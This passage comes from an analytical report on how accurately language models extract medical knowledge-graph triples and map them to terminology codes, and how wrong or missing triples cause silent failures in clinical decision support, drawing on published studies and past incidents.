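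The experts' result of 86% applies to the extracted triples before merging. Merging reduced 8.9 million triples to just under 3 million and may have lowered the precision. For example, if ten abstracts yield nine copies of one correct triple and one wrong triple, merging leaves one of each, and precision falls from 90% to 50%. The effect in MedKGent depends on how often its errors repeat and how many the conflict step removes. Zhang and colleagues did not have experts rate the merged graph.

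The paper presents the graph as a resource for research, not as a substitute for clinical evidence. Using it in decision support would require matching its concepts to the terminologies in patient records and testing it with clinicians.

### GraphMERT and its baseline

GraphMERT has 80 million parameters, about 1/400 as many as Qwen3-32B. Belova and colleagues trained it on 350,000 diabetes abstracts and 28,533 UMLS triples so that it would learn how curated triples use each relation.

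GraphMERT extracts triples with the help of Qwen3-32B, which first picks an entity from the text and a suitable relation, such as "non-alcoholic fatty liver disease, associated with". GraphMERT then predicts the 20 most likely words or parts of words to complete the triple, and Qwen3-32B combines some of them into a term, such as "obesity". The software rejects any term that uses anything outside those 20 predictions, and then any triple whose meaning is too far from the source text.

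For the baseline, Qwen3-32B extracted whole triples from the same abstracts by itself. Belova and colleagues found several recurring faults:

- It misunderstood relations. A "finding site" is the part of the body where a disease occurs, but the model produced "diabetes, has finding site, urban area".
- It linked things that merely appeared in the same abstract, as in "diabetes, has method, mammography".
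- It gave the same pair too many relations. Obesity and diabetes had seven, including "part of" and "has component".
- It reversed cause and effect. One triple made stroke the cause of paradoxical embolism, a clot that crosses from the veins to the arteries, when the clot can cause the stroke.

The model also repeated the same malformed triples in different parts of the collection. A system that treats repetition as evidence, as MedKGent does, would assign these triples higher confidence.

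Some of these judgements reflect the rules of the terminology as well as the medical facts. For obesity and diabetes, Belova and colleagues reject "cause of" and accept only "associated with", yet many clinicians would say that obesity helps cause type 2 diabetes.

GraphMERT made different mistakes. It left some terms incomplete, as in "gestational diabetes mellitus, associated with, twin", which should have ended in "twin pregnancy". It also overstated causal links. One triple listed diabetes as a cause of tuberculosis, but bacteria cause tuberculosis and diabetes only raises the risk.

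Belova and colleagues conclude that builders should avoid graphs generated by language models in medicine and other high-stakes fields. Their comparison is weaker than it looks from the gap between 69.8% and 40.2%. The filter for closeness to the source text removed about 91% of GraphMERT's candidate triples, and they describe no such filter for the baseline. Grok 4 Fast, a much larger general-purpose model, also scored higher than GraphMERT when Qwen3-32B was the judge, though GraphMERT scored higher, 79.7% to 73.3%, when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge.

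The judges were unreliable. On a separate test of whether triples used their relations properly, Qwen3-32B approved only 53.4% of the curated UMLS triples used to train GraphMERT, rejected about a third, and was unsure about most of the rest. Gemini approved 82.5% of the same triples. A low score from such a judge may therefore reflect the judge's own errors as well as faults in the generated triples.

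Belova and colleagues also tested the graphs indirectly, by having a language model use them to answer medical questions. It got 59.4% right with GraphMERT's graph and 50.2% with the baseline's. The test had only 69 questions, so the difference is about six questions. They point out that the answers mix information from the graph with what the answering model learned in training.

### Patient records and guidelines

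Yang and colleagues built their sepsis graph with GPT-4 from guidelines, review articles, a biomarker database and the records of about 10,000 patients at three hospitals in western China. The graph has 1,894 nodes and 2,021 relationships.

The F1 score of 76.8 combines a precision of 77.7 with a coverage of 75.8:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

The score measures only how well a model identifies entities, such as drugs and symptoms, in patient records, and not how many of the 2,021 relationships are correct, which matters more for advice. GPT-4 correctly identified "sepsis" and "exercise", for example, but connected them wrongly in "Sepsis caused by exercise". It also recommended an irrelevant cholesterol test for sepsis. Yang and colleagues reviewed the output by hand to remove such errors, but do not say how many they found.

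Patient records add another difficulty because they describe what happened to particular people. Pneumonia is the most common complication of sepsis in the graph, but it is also one of the most common causes of sepsis. A record that lists both may not make clear which came first, so some of these links may reverse cause and effect.

Guidelines are closer to the general statements that a knowledge base needs, but extraction from them can still be very inaccurate. Hu and colleagues used three models to extract triples from the 2024 edition of a Chinese diabetes guideline. They sorted the triples into three groups by fit with the expected entities, relations and types, and experts labelled a sample. The estimated precision was 0.6% in the group with the worst fit, 24% in the middle group and 47.6% in the best, so even a triple of the right form was more likely to be wrong than right.

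The sample contained 859 wrong triples. Of these, 58% contradicted the source passage or had no support in it. Another 21% had the wrong entity or the wrong boundaries for it, and 11% had an imprecise relation. The rest omitted a condition (7%) or reversed the subject and object (3%). All three models produced the same 82 wrong triples, so agreement between models did not guarantee that a triple was correct.

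The result is far below the 86% for MedKGent, possibly because Zhang and colleagues accepted imprecise relations, used a much shorter list of relations and discarded triples that appeared in fewer than 60% of runs. Hu and colleagues also had much better results with their main set of guidelines, where experts had helped review and standardise the triples. In a sample from that set, about 94% of the triples in the highest quality tier were correct.

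### Results from 2026 models

The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. Chen and colleagues first published a study in October 2025, but a revised version tests models from 2026. They gave seven models 17 research papers on child mental well-being, about 3,200 sentences in all, without supplying a list of relations. GPT-4.1 rated the triples from 0 to 5 on accuracy (how exactly they reflected the text) and comprehensiveness (how much of the text they covered).

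The table shows three of the 2026 models and GPT-4o, from 2024. The last two columns come from part of the collection.

| Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Links extracted | Share of nodes in the largest connected part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.83 | 4.95 | 6,601 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.64 | 4.88 | 6,346 | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.59 | 4.83 | 5,954 | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.41 | 4.62 | 3,994 | 0.6% |

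All four models scored at least 4.96 for relevance, so they rarely added anything the text did not contain. GPT-5.4 extracted about two-thirds more links than GPT-4o and was also more accurate. These results are much more encouraging than those for Qwen3-32B, but the average of 4.83 is a quality rating and can't be converted into a percentage of correct triples. A score of 4 means high quality with minor issues, and a minor issue in a triple about a drug could still matter.

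Five experts checked the judge, GPT-4.1, on 249 triples from GPT-5.4. Their scores matched the judge's exactly in 81% of cases overall, but in only 67% for accuracy. The results also may not carry over to guidelines on drug treatment, because the papers deal with child development.

Accurate triples do not necessarily form a useful graph. Although GPT-5.4 had the best scores, the largest connected part of its graph held only 0.4% of the nodes. One reason is that models turned long phrases into single nodes, such as one describing the link between how much television infants watched at 12 months and their cognitive skills at four and a half. A query about television viewing might miss that node.

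Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by having the models split long phrases into parts and link specific terms to broader ones. The largest connected group of nodes grew to 73% of all nodes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to 2% for GPT-5.4. Some connections may be wrong, so having more of them is not always better. Gemini split phrases more often than GPT-5.4, sometimes unnecessarily.

### What a source passage can and cannot do

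MedKGent stores the PubMed number of every abstract that yielded a triple, and Hu and colleagues store the identifier of each guideline passage, so that reviewers can compare a triple with its source. In Hu and colleagues' graph, the triple "patients with hyperuricemia, use with caution, diuretics" is linked to two passages. According to one of them, people with high uric acid should use diuretics with caution, but people with gout should avoid them. Software that reads only the triple misses this distinction, which a reviewer can find by opening the passage.

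Comparing extracted information with its source can also reveal mistakes in the source. Chen and colleagues traced a small discrepancy in one of their answers, 1.77 instead of 1.78, to an inconsistency in the original paper. But a triple that matches an outdated guideline will still pass this comparison.

A model can still misread a passage it is given, as the 859 wrong guideline triples show. Providing the passage presumably reduces errors compared with relying on recall, but none of these studies tested the same model on the same triples without the text, so they do not show by how much.

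Omissions are harder to find than misreadings. MedKGent kept at least one triple from only 35% of the abstracts. Some of the others contained nothing to extract, but the system also dropped triples with low scores or faulty formatting. Abstracts also often leave out doses and results for particular groups of patients, which may appear only in the full paper.

Different models also extract different triples from the same guidelines. Hu and colleagues ran GPT-4, GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus on their main set of guidelines and kept 15,636 triples after review. Only 937 of these came from all three models. Some of the difference is probably in wording, but a builder who used a single model would have missed many correct triples. Checking stored triples against their source passages would not reveal the missing ones. To find them, a reviewer would have to read the guideline and compare it with everything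 the model extracted.

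## Matching names to codes and keeping the conditions of a statement

A model may name the right drug for a disease and still leave a bad triple in the knowledge base. The software has to convert each name to a terminology code and may choose the wrong one. The triple also has only three parts, so it can't include the conditions under which the statement is true.

### Why models invent codes

In SNOMED CT, the code for type 2 diabetes is 44054006 and the code for type 1 diabetes is 46635009. If a triple has no code for its disease, a query will not find it, and if the code is wrong, the query will return the triple for the wrong patients.

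The simplest way to get a code is to ask the model for it. This works only if the model learned the code in training, because nothing in the number 44054006 suggests diabetes, and codes are much rarer than names in training data. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, measured this difference for the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a terminology of signs and symptoms. Their searches of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, returned an average of 30,903 hits for a term's name and 1.1 for its identifier.

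When given the exact name of each of 18,988 HPO terms and asked for its identifier, GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama 3.1 405B got 9.3%. About 40% of the terms had never been used to describe a disease in the HPO's annotations, and the success rate for these was 0.3%.

A language model writes a code piece by piece, so it can produce one that looks right but does not exist. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models on hospital discharge summaries. In one version of the test, the researchers marked the phrases and the models only had to supply the SNOMED CT codes. The last column of the table is 100% minus the other two.

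| Model | Correct code | Code that does not exist | Real code, but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 13.6% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 19.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 14.3% | 55.9% |

Non-existent codes are the easier problem. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit calculated from the others, and at least 96% of the different codes the models invented broke the format rules, nearly always because this digit was wrong. Software can reject those immediately and catch the rest by looking up every code in the current release, but neither check detects a real code for the wrong concept.

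The figures for correct codes are less certain than those for invented ones, because checking whether a code exists does not depend on the reference answers. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells competing coding software, and they used that software to produce many of those answers. They also counted a code as wrong if it was slightly broader or narrower than the reference.

Some errors did not fit clearly into either group. About 4% of the different codes the models gave without a search tool were real but retired. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a terminology for laboratory tests and other observations. For "MCV", a measure of red blood cell size, it gave the right LOINC code in some places and the code for the largest dimension of a tumour in others.

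Related diseases have neighbouring ICD-10 codes, which makes a small mistake harder to notice. Type 1 diabetes is E10 and type 2 is E11, so one wrong digit gives a valid code for a different disease.

An older study shows how common such mistakes were. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the official descriptions of 15,950 codes from ICD-10-CM, the US version, and it returned the exact code for 33.9%. Most of its wrong codes were real codes for something else, and only 18.5% did not exist. On a sample of 200 weighted towards the codes the hospital used most, it got 75.5% right, so a test on common diseases would have made it look much more accurate.

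### Matching by embeddings

Darth Vecdor, like many other systems, uses embeddings to match the model's wording to a code. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The software computes a vector for the model's answer and one for each name in the terminology, then picks the name at the smallest cosine distance:

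Cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors. The dot product a · b is the first number in a times the first in b, plus the second times the second, and so on. |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the model answers "adult-onset diabetes", an old name for type 2 diabetes. The terminology lists "type 2 diabetes mellitus" under one code and "juvenile-onset diabetes", an old name for type 1, under another. With vectors of only three numbers, the calculation might look like this:

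| Text | Vector | Length | Distance from the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult-onset diabetes | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | – |
| juvenile-onset diabetes | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 1 − 8/9 = 0.11 |
| type 2 diabetes mellitus | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 1 − 11/15 = 0.27 |

The software picks "juvenile-onset diabetes", which shares two of its three words with the answer, and assigns the triple the code for type 1 diabetes.

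Handler had this problem with an embedding model trained on biomedical text. Phrases with the same words often seemed closer than phrases with the same meaning, especially when one phrase was longer than the other. Handler judged the matching inadequate, and averaging the vectors of all the names for a concept did not solve the problem.

Handler's impression was that rewording improved the matches more, but there are no measurements. Darth Vecdor can ask the language model to rewrite both the answer and the terminology's names in the same style, such as plain English, before comparing them. "Fracture of an unspecified upper extremity digit" then becomes "broken finger" or "finger fracture", which is much closer to what a model would write. Rewording also takes extra queries and can shift the meaning slightly. For example, "digit" includes the thumb, which not everyone would call a finger.

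The closest match is not always right, so Darth Vecdor stores the best four by default to improve the chance of including the right one. A person or program still has to choose among them. If a builder treated all four as correct, each answer could add three false triples to the knowledge base along with the true one.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OntologyAligner*, tested the method on 13,390 phrases that already had HPO codes. Picking the nearest vector gave the right code for 80.8% of them. Their full system, which adds a language model and other steps, reached 86.8%. It was right for 99.9% of the phrases that exactly matched a name for the concept, but for only 58.1% of those that shared no words with any of its names.

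### Letting a model choose from a list

In Song and colleagues' system, an embedding search produces a list of candidates. A language model then reads their names, synonyms and definitions and picks one, and this step accounted for most of the improvement. The choice of model made little difference. In a smaller test of 2,100 phrases, the system got 87.7% right with GPT-5.6-sol and 88.6% with Claude Opus 5. A list of three candidates worked about as well as one of 20, which suggests that Darth Vecdor's list of four is long enough if a good model makes the final choice.

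The remaining mistakes can be subtle. For "lack of sleep features", the language model chose "Sleep disturbance" instead of "Insomnia", the correct and narrower concept directly beneath it in the HPO. A final step that uses the hierarchy corrected this error, but it added only 0.1 percentage points across all the phrases. Whether such an error matters depends on how the match is used. For example, a drug that treats insomnia doesn't necessarily treat sleepwalking, which is also a sleep disturbance.

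Choosing from a list also worked well in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, which tested 33 models on 437 clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. The codes came from the International Classification of Primary Care, which has only several hundred. Twenty-eight of the models had an F1 score above 0.8.

Born and colleagues had much worse results with SNOMED CT. Giving the models five candidate codes for each phrase almost eliminated invented codes, but F1 scores fell to 0.19–0.23, compared with 0.44–0.61 when the same models wrote codes from memory. The search was probably the cause. It compared each phrase with only one formal name per concept and ignored synonyms, so the right code may often have been missing from the list. Abbreviations such as "MCV", which look nothing like a formal name, caused the most trouble.

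Another option is to let the model search the code books. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, did this for ICD-10-CM and accepted only codes that the model had found in its searches, which ruled out invented codes. For notes with rare codes, Claude Opus 4.6's F1 score rose from 0.18 to 0.35. The scores are low partly because the model had to find every code that a professional coder would assign to a whole discharge summary, which is harder than coding one name. But between 74% and 95% of the wrong codes, depending on the model, were ones that the model had looked up and still submitted.

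How a model is set up can matter more than which model is used. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* compared five ways of using GPT-5 to code brain tumour operations. One produced 105 hallucinated codes and another produced 2. These counts include both codes that don't exist and real codes that GPT-5 misinterpreted.

A builder can also leave uncertain cases to a person. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) tested four models that return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. On text tasks, the models got 76% to 83% of answers right overall, but 96% to 99% right in the half where they were most confident. These tasks ranged from exam questions to reading reports, so the figures may not apply to code matching.

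*Synthetic Hospital* (2026), which describes a set of artificial patient records, discards any SNOMED CT code the language model proposes. Its software first looks for an exact match on the name, then tries looser methods, and uses embeddings last. It accepts the nearest diagnosis only if the cosine similarity (1 minus the distance) is at least 0.70. In the diabetes example above, both candidates would pass, with similarities of 0.89 and 0.73, so the cut-off would not have prevented the mistake. A cut-off mainly helps when the terminology contains nothing close to the right concept.

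Before one of its looser comparisons, the software also removes numbers from the names of findings, and the word "history" from the end. This produces more matches but can change the meaning. For example, "smoking history" becomes "smoking", although the patient may have stopped years ago.

### What a triple leaves out

Even when its codes are correct, the statement "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes" omits much of the information on the drug's label. The US label for ordinary metformin tablets covers use alongside diet and exercise in adults and children aged 10 or older. It sets a maximum dose, which is lower for children, and rules out use in patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

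The label's limits on kidney function are harder to store. They use the eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size:

- Below 30, patients must not take metformin.
- From 30 to 45, doctors should generally not start it.
- If the eGFR of someone already taking it falls below 45, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing.

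Software that uses the triple to look up treatments for a patient with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 20 will return metformin. Adding "metformin, contraindicated in, severe kidney impairment" helps only if the query also looks for contraindications and the patient's record includes a code for severe kidney impairment. Many records hold only the laboratory result. The second triple also doesn't help with a patient whose eGFR is 40, for whom the right advice depends on whether they already take the drug.

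Converting a statement to a triple also removes its date and the strength of its evidence. A treatment supported by large trials and one described in a single case report produce triples of the same form. Until 2016, the US label for metformin based its kidney limit on blood creatinine, which excluded some patients who may now take the drug. A triple extracted from an old label would look no different from one from the current label.

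### Several meanings of "treats"

The relation can be ambiguous too. All three of these triples could come from a model or a medical article:

| Triple | Status in the United States |
|---|---|
| metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes | Approved use |
| metformin, treats, polycystic ovary syndrome | Off-label use: doctors prescribe it, but the regulator has not approved it for this condition |
| metformin, treats, breast cancer | Researchers have tested it in trials, but it is not an established treatment |

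Software that reads only the word "treats" would handle these statements the same way. The third could come from an article that calls metformin a "treatment" simply because patients in a trial received it. "Treats" can also mean curing a disease or relieving its symptoms. "Paracetamol, treats, influenza" is reasonable if it means reducing fever, but paracetamol does not act against the virus.

People can disagree about what a drug treats even with its label in front of them. Xyrem is labelled for treating cataplexy (sudden muscle weakness) or excessive daytime sleepiness in patients with narcolepsy. A hand-made knowledge graph of neurological drugs lists narcolepsy as Xyrem's target. GPT-4 instead classed narcolepsy as an accompanying disease, and Alharbi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Generative AI in Constructing Knowledge Graphs*, accept that this was not entirely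 wrong.

### Reversed relations

Most medical relations have a direction. Warfarin can cause haemorrhage because it prevents clotting, so recording "warfarin, treats, haemorrhage" instead of "warfarin, causes, haemorrhage" would recommend the drug for patients it could kill. GPT-4o mini made an error of this kind when it listed anticoagulation as a treatment for haemorrhage.

The subject and object can also change places. Software can detect some of these swaps by checking each term's type. It can reject "type 2 diabetes, treats, metformin" because a disease cannot treat a drug. The check misses swaps between two diseases, such as "heart failure, causes, heart attack", which is a plausible reversal because a heart attack often leads to heart failure.

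An unclear relation name can cause the same mistake even when the model makes no error. Handler's relation "has_complication_of" runs from myocardial infarction to its complication, heart failure, but a programmer could read it in the opposite direction and write a query that warns about the wrong disease. A name such as "has_complication" would be clearer.

### Keeping the conditions

One remedy is to add fields to each triple. Many graph databases allow a link to carry its own properties. In a database that stores only triples, the builder gives the whole statement an identifier and attaches each detail to it, as in "statement 17, has minimum age, 10". The metformin statement might then have these fields:

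| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Drug | metformin, ordinary tablets |
| Disease | type 2 diabetes |
| Status | approved in the United States |
| Minimum age | 10 |
| Minimum eGFR to start | 45 |
| Minimum eGFR to continue | 30, with a review below 45 |

Each added field is something else for the model to get wrong and for a reviewer to check. If a model fills in each of five fields correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, all five will be right in about 77% of statements. An empty field can mean either that the drug has no kidney limit or that the model failed to find one. The fields have no effect unless the query uses them and the patient's record contains the matching data.

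Builders can also replace "treats" with separate relations, such as "approved for", "used off-label for" and "under trial for". This makes queries safer, but the source often lacks the information needed to choose between them. An article about metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome may omit whether any regulator has approved that use. Approval also varies by country and changes over time. A builder could record a use as approved only if it comes from a drug label and put all other uses under a vaguer relation, but this would treat a well-supported off-label use like an unproven one.

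Alharbi and colleagues tried to extract the conditions of a statement from 174 sentences in the hand-made graph of neurological drugs, each describing what a drug is for. Under one label in their paper, clonidine injection is approved for use with opiates to treat severe pain in cancer patients. The triple "clonidine, treats, severe pain" would omit the cancer patients and the opiates.

GPT-4 received three prompts. The first asked for plain triples and produced 442. The second asked for context of any kind and produced 911, but GPT-4 made up 140 types of context, many of them synonyms, such as "treatment" and "medical treatment". The third supplied a fixed list of types with definitions. With this prompt, GPT-4 produced 621 triples and found context in 71% of the sentences, so plain triples would have left out information from most of them.

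The researchers then labelled all the sentences by hand and compared their labels with the results of the third prompt. GPT-4 was right for 63.5% of the items. Another 18.2% were not in the researchers' labels at all, 9.8% had the wrong type, and GPT-4 missed 8.5%. The results varied widely between types:

| Type of information | Precision | Coverage | Items in the hand-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
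| Age group | 0.91 | 0.96 | 71 |
| Target disease | 0.81 | 0.79 | 214 |
| Symptom | 0.67 | 0.70 | 66 |
| Other condition on use | 0.56 | 0.77 | 65 |
| Drug prescribed alongside | 0.43 | 0.83 | 12 |
| Accompanying disease | 0.58 | 0.28 | 25 |
| Past treatment | 0.14 | 0.17 | 6 |

Age groups are easy to extract because labels state them in standard phrases. The wording of the other conditions varies more, and almost half of those GPT-4 extracted were wrong. Newer models would probably do better. The results in rows with few items are unreliable.

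The sentences came only from descriptions of what each drug is for, so even a better model would miss conditions stated elsewhere in the label. In metformin's US label, for example, the kidney limits appear under dosage, contraindications and warnings. A builder who wants to keep these limits has to extract those sections too and attach the results to the right statement.

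## How a wrong triple becomes wrong advice without being noticed

The effect of a triple depends on the query that uses it. The same false triple can make one program show a clinician the wrong drug and make another omit a necessary warning. A wrong or missing triple is a silent error if it changes or suppresses advice without any visible sign of failure.

### A bleeding patient drops off the list

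The query for untreated patients flags anyone who has a disease but takes none of the drugs listed for it. Suppose the knowledge base contains "anticoagulation, treats, haemorrhage", the error that GPT-4o mini made while Handler was developing Darth Vecdor. Suppose also that the software expands "anticoagulation" into individual drugs such as warfarin. If a patient's record lists a haemorrhage and a prescription for warfarin, the query finds warfarin among the treatments for haemorrhage, counts the patient as treated and shows no notice.

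Warfarin puts this patient in more danger than most, but the patient is missing from the list. Bleeding patients who take no anticoagulant still appear on it, so a clinician could check every name and find nothing wrong.

The triple also causes the query to miss more patients than a random error would. If the knowledge base wrongly listed a glaucoma drug as a treatment for haemorrhage, the query would miss few patients, since few people with a haemorrhage take one. But anticoagulants are common among people with a haemorrhage because these drugs contribute to bleeding. When a model confuses "causes" with "treats", the query tends to miss the patients whose drug may be causing the problem.

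### Which errors leave a visible sign

A missing triple has the opposite effect in this query. If the knowledge base lacks "insulin, treats, type 2 diabetes", the query produces a notice of untreated diabetes for a patient who takes only insulin. The clinician sees the insulin on the record, dismisses the notice and may report the fault.

The pattern reverses for alerts about contraindicated drugs. A false triple produces a needless warning, which annoys people, while a missing triple means no warning appears. The table compares five uses.

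| Use | Effect of a false triple | Effect of a missing triple |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for untreated disease | An untreated patient gets no notice (silent) | A treated patient gets a notice (visible) |
| Alert for a contraindicated drug | A needless warning appears (visible) | No warning appears (silent) |
| List of treatments | A wrong drug appears (visible) | A suitable drug is absent (silent unless the clinician expects it) |
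| List of possible diagnoses | A wrong disease appears or ranks too high (visible) | The right disease is absent or ranks too low (mostly silent) |
| Quality report | The total is wrong (silent) | The total is wrong (silent) |

A "visible" error is one that a clinician could notice, but clinicians do not always notice it. They would notice an obviously wrong treatment for haemorrhage but might miss a wrong treatment for a rare disease.

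Errors are hardest to notice in quality reports because these combine many patients into one number. If the reported share of patients with heart disease who take a recommended drug is 82% when the true figure is 78%, the number doesn't look odd. Someone would have to check individual records to find the error.

Whether anyone notices missing treatments also depends on how the programmer writes the query. If the knowledge base lists no treatments for a disease, a simple query flags every patient who has it, while a query that skips such diseases flags none of them.

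### Silent failures in conventional decision support

No knowledge base filled by a language model is known to be in routine clinical use, so there is no track record for judging whether such a knowledge base harms patients. Conventional decision support has a long record, and Adam Wright, a US medical informatics researcher, has led several studies of its malfunctions.

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) contains the closest parallels to the bleeding patient. It describes nine faults involving how patients take a drug, such as by mouth or as eye drops. Many alerts rely on a value set, a list of codes for one concept, such as "drugs that help people stop smoking". A value set serves the same purpose as a group of "treats" triples.

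One organisation's alert suggested treatment for smokers who were not receiving any. Its value set, the list of drugs that counted as treatment, included varenicline, which was then available only as a tablet for stopping smoking. In 2021 the US regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The value set identified drugs by ingredient, so it automatically included the spray, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. One of the researchers discovered the fault after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checking the list.

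At several organisations, timolol eye drops for glaucoma counted as a beta-blocker, a class of drug that many heart patients need. As a result, an alert that should have recommended a beta-blocker did not appear for patients who used the drops but took no other beta-blocker.

A correct triple could fail in the same way. "Varenicline, treats, nicotine dependence" was reasonable before the spray existed, but if a builder had coded the drug by ingredient, the triple would have come to cover the spray without any edit. RxNorm also links drugs to their uses by ingredient, without specifying the route of administration.

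Needless alerts were easier to find. When one system recommended blood tests for patients on cyclosporine eye drops, clinicians left comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" Comments like this exposed three of the nine faults, and all three had caused needless alerts.

### How long the faults lasted

The main evidence on how long faults last comes from Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. They studied four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. After finding the first by chance, they graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared. They then fitted a trend to the normal periods and used it to estimate how many alerts were missing or excessive during each fault.

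| Fault | Estimated effect | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code for the heart drug amiodarone changed, but the alert still used the old one | 9,774 missing alerts | Over three years | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Someone added two stray conditions to an alert for lead tests in young children | 176,708 missing alerts | 850 days | The researchers saw the gap on a graph |
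| A software upgrade affected the whole alert system | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Users reported it immediately |
| A drug classification service reported that no drugs were antiplatelets | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately |

These figures count alerts, and one patient can trigger the same alert many times, so the number of patients affected was much smaller.

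The two faults that suppressed alerts lasted for years, while the two that produced extra alerts lasted for days or weeks. After the software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy displayed reminders for mammograms and cervical smears. The antiplatelet fault had the same effect as a set of missing triples. The software no longer classified aspirin as an antiplatelet drug, so it prompted clinicians to prescribe an antiplatelet to heart patients who were already taking aspirin.

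The amiodarone fault was hard to see even on a graph. The drug can damage the thyroid, so the alert recommended a thyroid test for patients who had taken it for at least a year without a recent test. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099. Existing patients kept the old code, which the alert still recognized, and new patients would not have triggered the alert for a year anyway. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly, as new patients replaced old ones.

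The lead test fault shows why builders need a record of changes. The hospital's change log had no entry for the edit, and a separate automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to see what had happened. The edit had added conditions that checked the child's sex and smoking status but specified no values, so they were never true. The researchers never learned why someone had added them.

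Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which analysts or users had noticed, and could not classify another nine anomalies. In one of the four, someone had added anticoagulants to the drugs that switch off a reminder to prescribe antiplatelets. This error, which resembles a false triple, should have reduced the number of reminders, but it at least doubled, and the hospital's staff could not explain why.

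### What users report and what they miss

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, describes a larger collection of 68 cases from 14 US sites, gathered through interviews, surveys, alert counts and the comments of clinicians who had dismissed alerts. Users had reported 37 of the cases, which shows how much hospitals depend on them to find faults. Alerts appeared when they should not have in 33 cases and failed to appear in 18. In most of the others, the alert displayed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action.

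These numbers probably undercount missing alerts, because users rarely report an alert they never saw. At one hospital, an outside service that judged whether scans were appropriate stopped sending results for four days. No alerts appeared, and nobody complained. The hospital found out only because an automatic monitor detected that the daily count had dropped from over 1,000 to zero.

The 68 cases do not show how often malfunctions occur, because the team collected them from people who knew of one or from data that looked unusual. The 2016 study included a survey of 29 hospital executives in charge of medical information systems. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and none was totally confident that their organisation could catch every fault before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative.

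There is even less information on harm. Wright and colleagues wanted to classify their 68 cases by clinical impact but had too little data. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a 2022 legal review, reports that people have attributed serious clinical lapses to decision support and that some of these lapses harmed patients.

### Wrong codes behind normal-looking results

Faulty codes can also produce advice that looks normal. The QRISK2 calculator estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. In April 2016 the company TPP found that its record system for general practices was converting medical codes incorrectly before passing them to the calculator. The UK regulator, MHRA (2016), warned that some scores were too high and others too low. Digital Health (2016) reported that up to 270,000 patients were affected.

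The calculator itself worked. According to guidance published by Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, scores were unaffected if the doctor cleared the form and entered the patient's data by hand. A wrong score looked like any other percentage, so a doctor had little reason to suspect it.

TPP fixed the software fault in June 2016, but wrong scores remained in patients' files, including those of people who had since moved to another practice. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 per affected patient, funded by TPP, to review the records and update treatment where necessary. Practices had until October 2017 to do this. The regulator judged the overall risk to patients to be low.

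The US Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reported a similar fault at veterans' hospitals in *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (VA OIG, 2024). A new record system sent wrong drug identifiers to a shared database, which hospitals on the older system used to check new prescriptions for interactions, duplicates and allergies.

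Some of the wrong identifiers dated from October 2020, but staff did not discover the problem until March 2023. Related faults also corrupted allergy information, and about 250,000 patients were potentially at risk in all. Officials could not say whether any had been harmed. The original tests checked that the data reached the database but not that it was accurate when the older system used it.

### What carries over to knowledge bases built with language models

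These cases suggest that a hospital should not wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues recommend monitoring alerts continuously and retesting existing rules after every relevant change. They also want someone other than the builder to do the testing, and a reliable way to tell the people who maintain alerts when a code changes. All of these measures would help with a knowledge base built by a language model.

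Monitoring the number of alerts would work less well, because it detects changes, and a triple that is wrong from the first day causes no change. Over half of the 68 malfunctions had been present since the alert went live. A newly built knowledge base may contain thousands of false triples on its first day, and the alert counts from that day would become the baseline.

A single query may also cover thousands of diseases. If the untreated-patient query stopped producing notices for one uncommon disease, the total would barely change. The lead test fault stood out because that one alert had its own graph, which fell to zero. A hospital could count notices for each disease separately, but rare diseases would produce too few to show a reliable pattern. The automatic method that Kassakian and colleagues tested missed an anomaly in an alert that appeared fewer than ten times a day.

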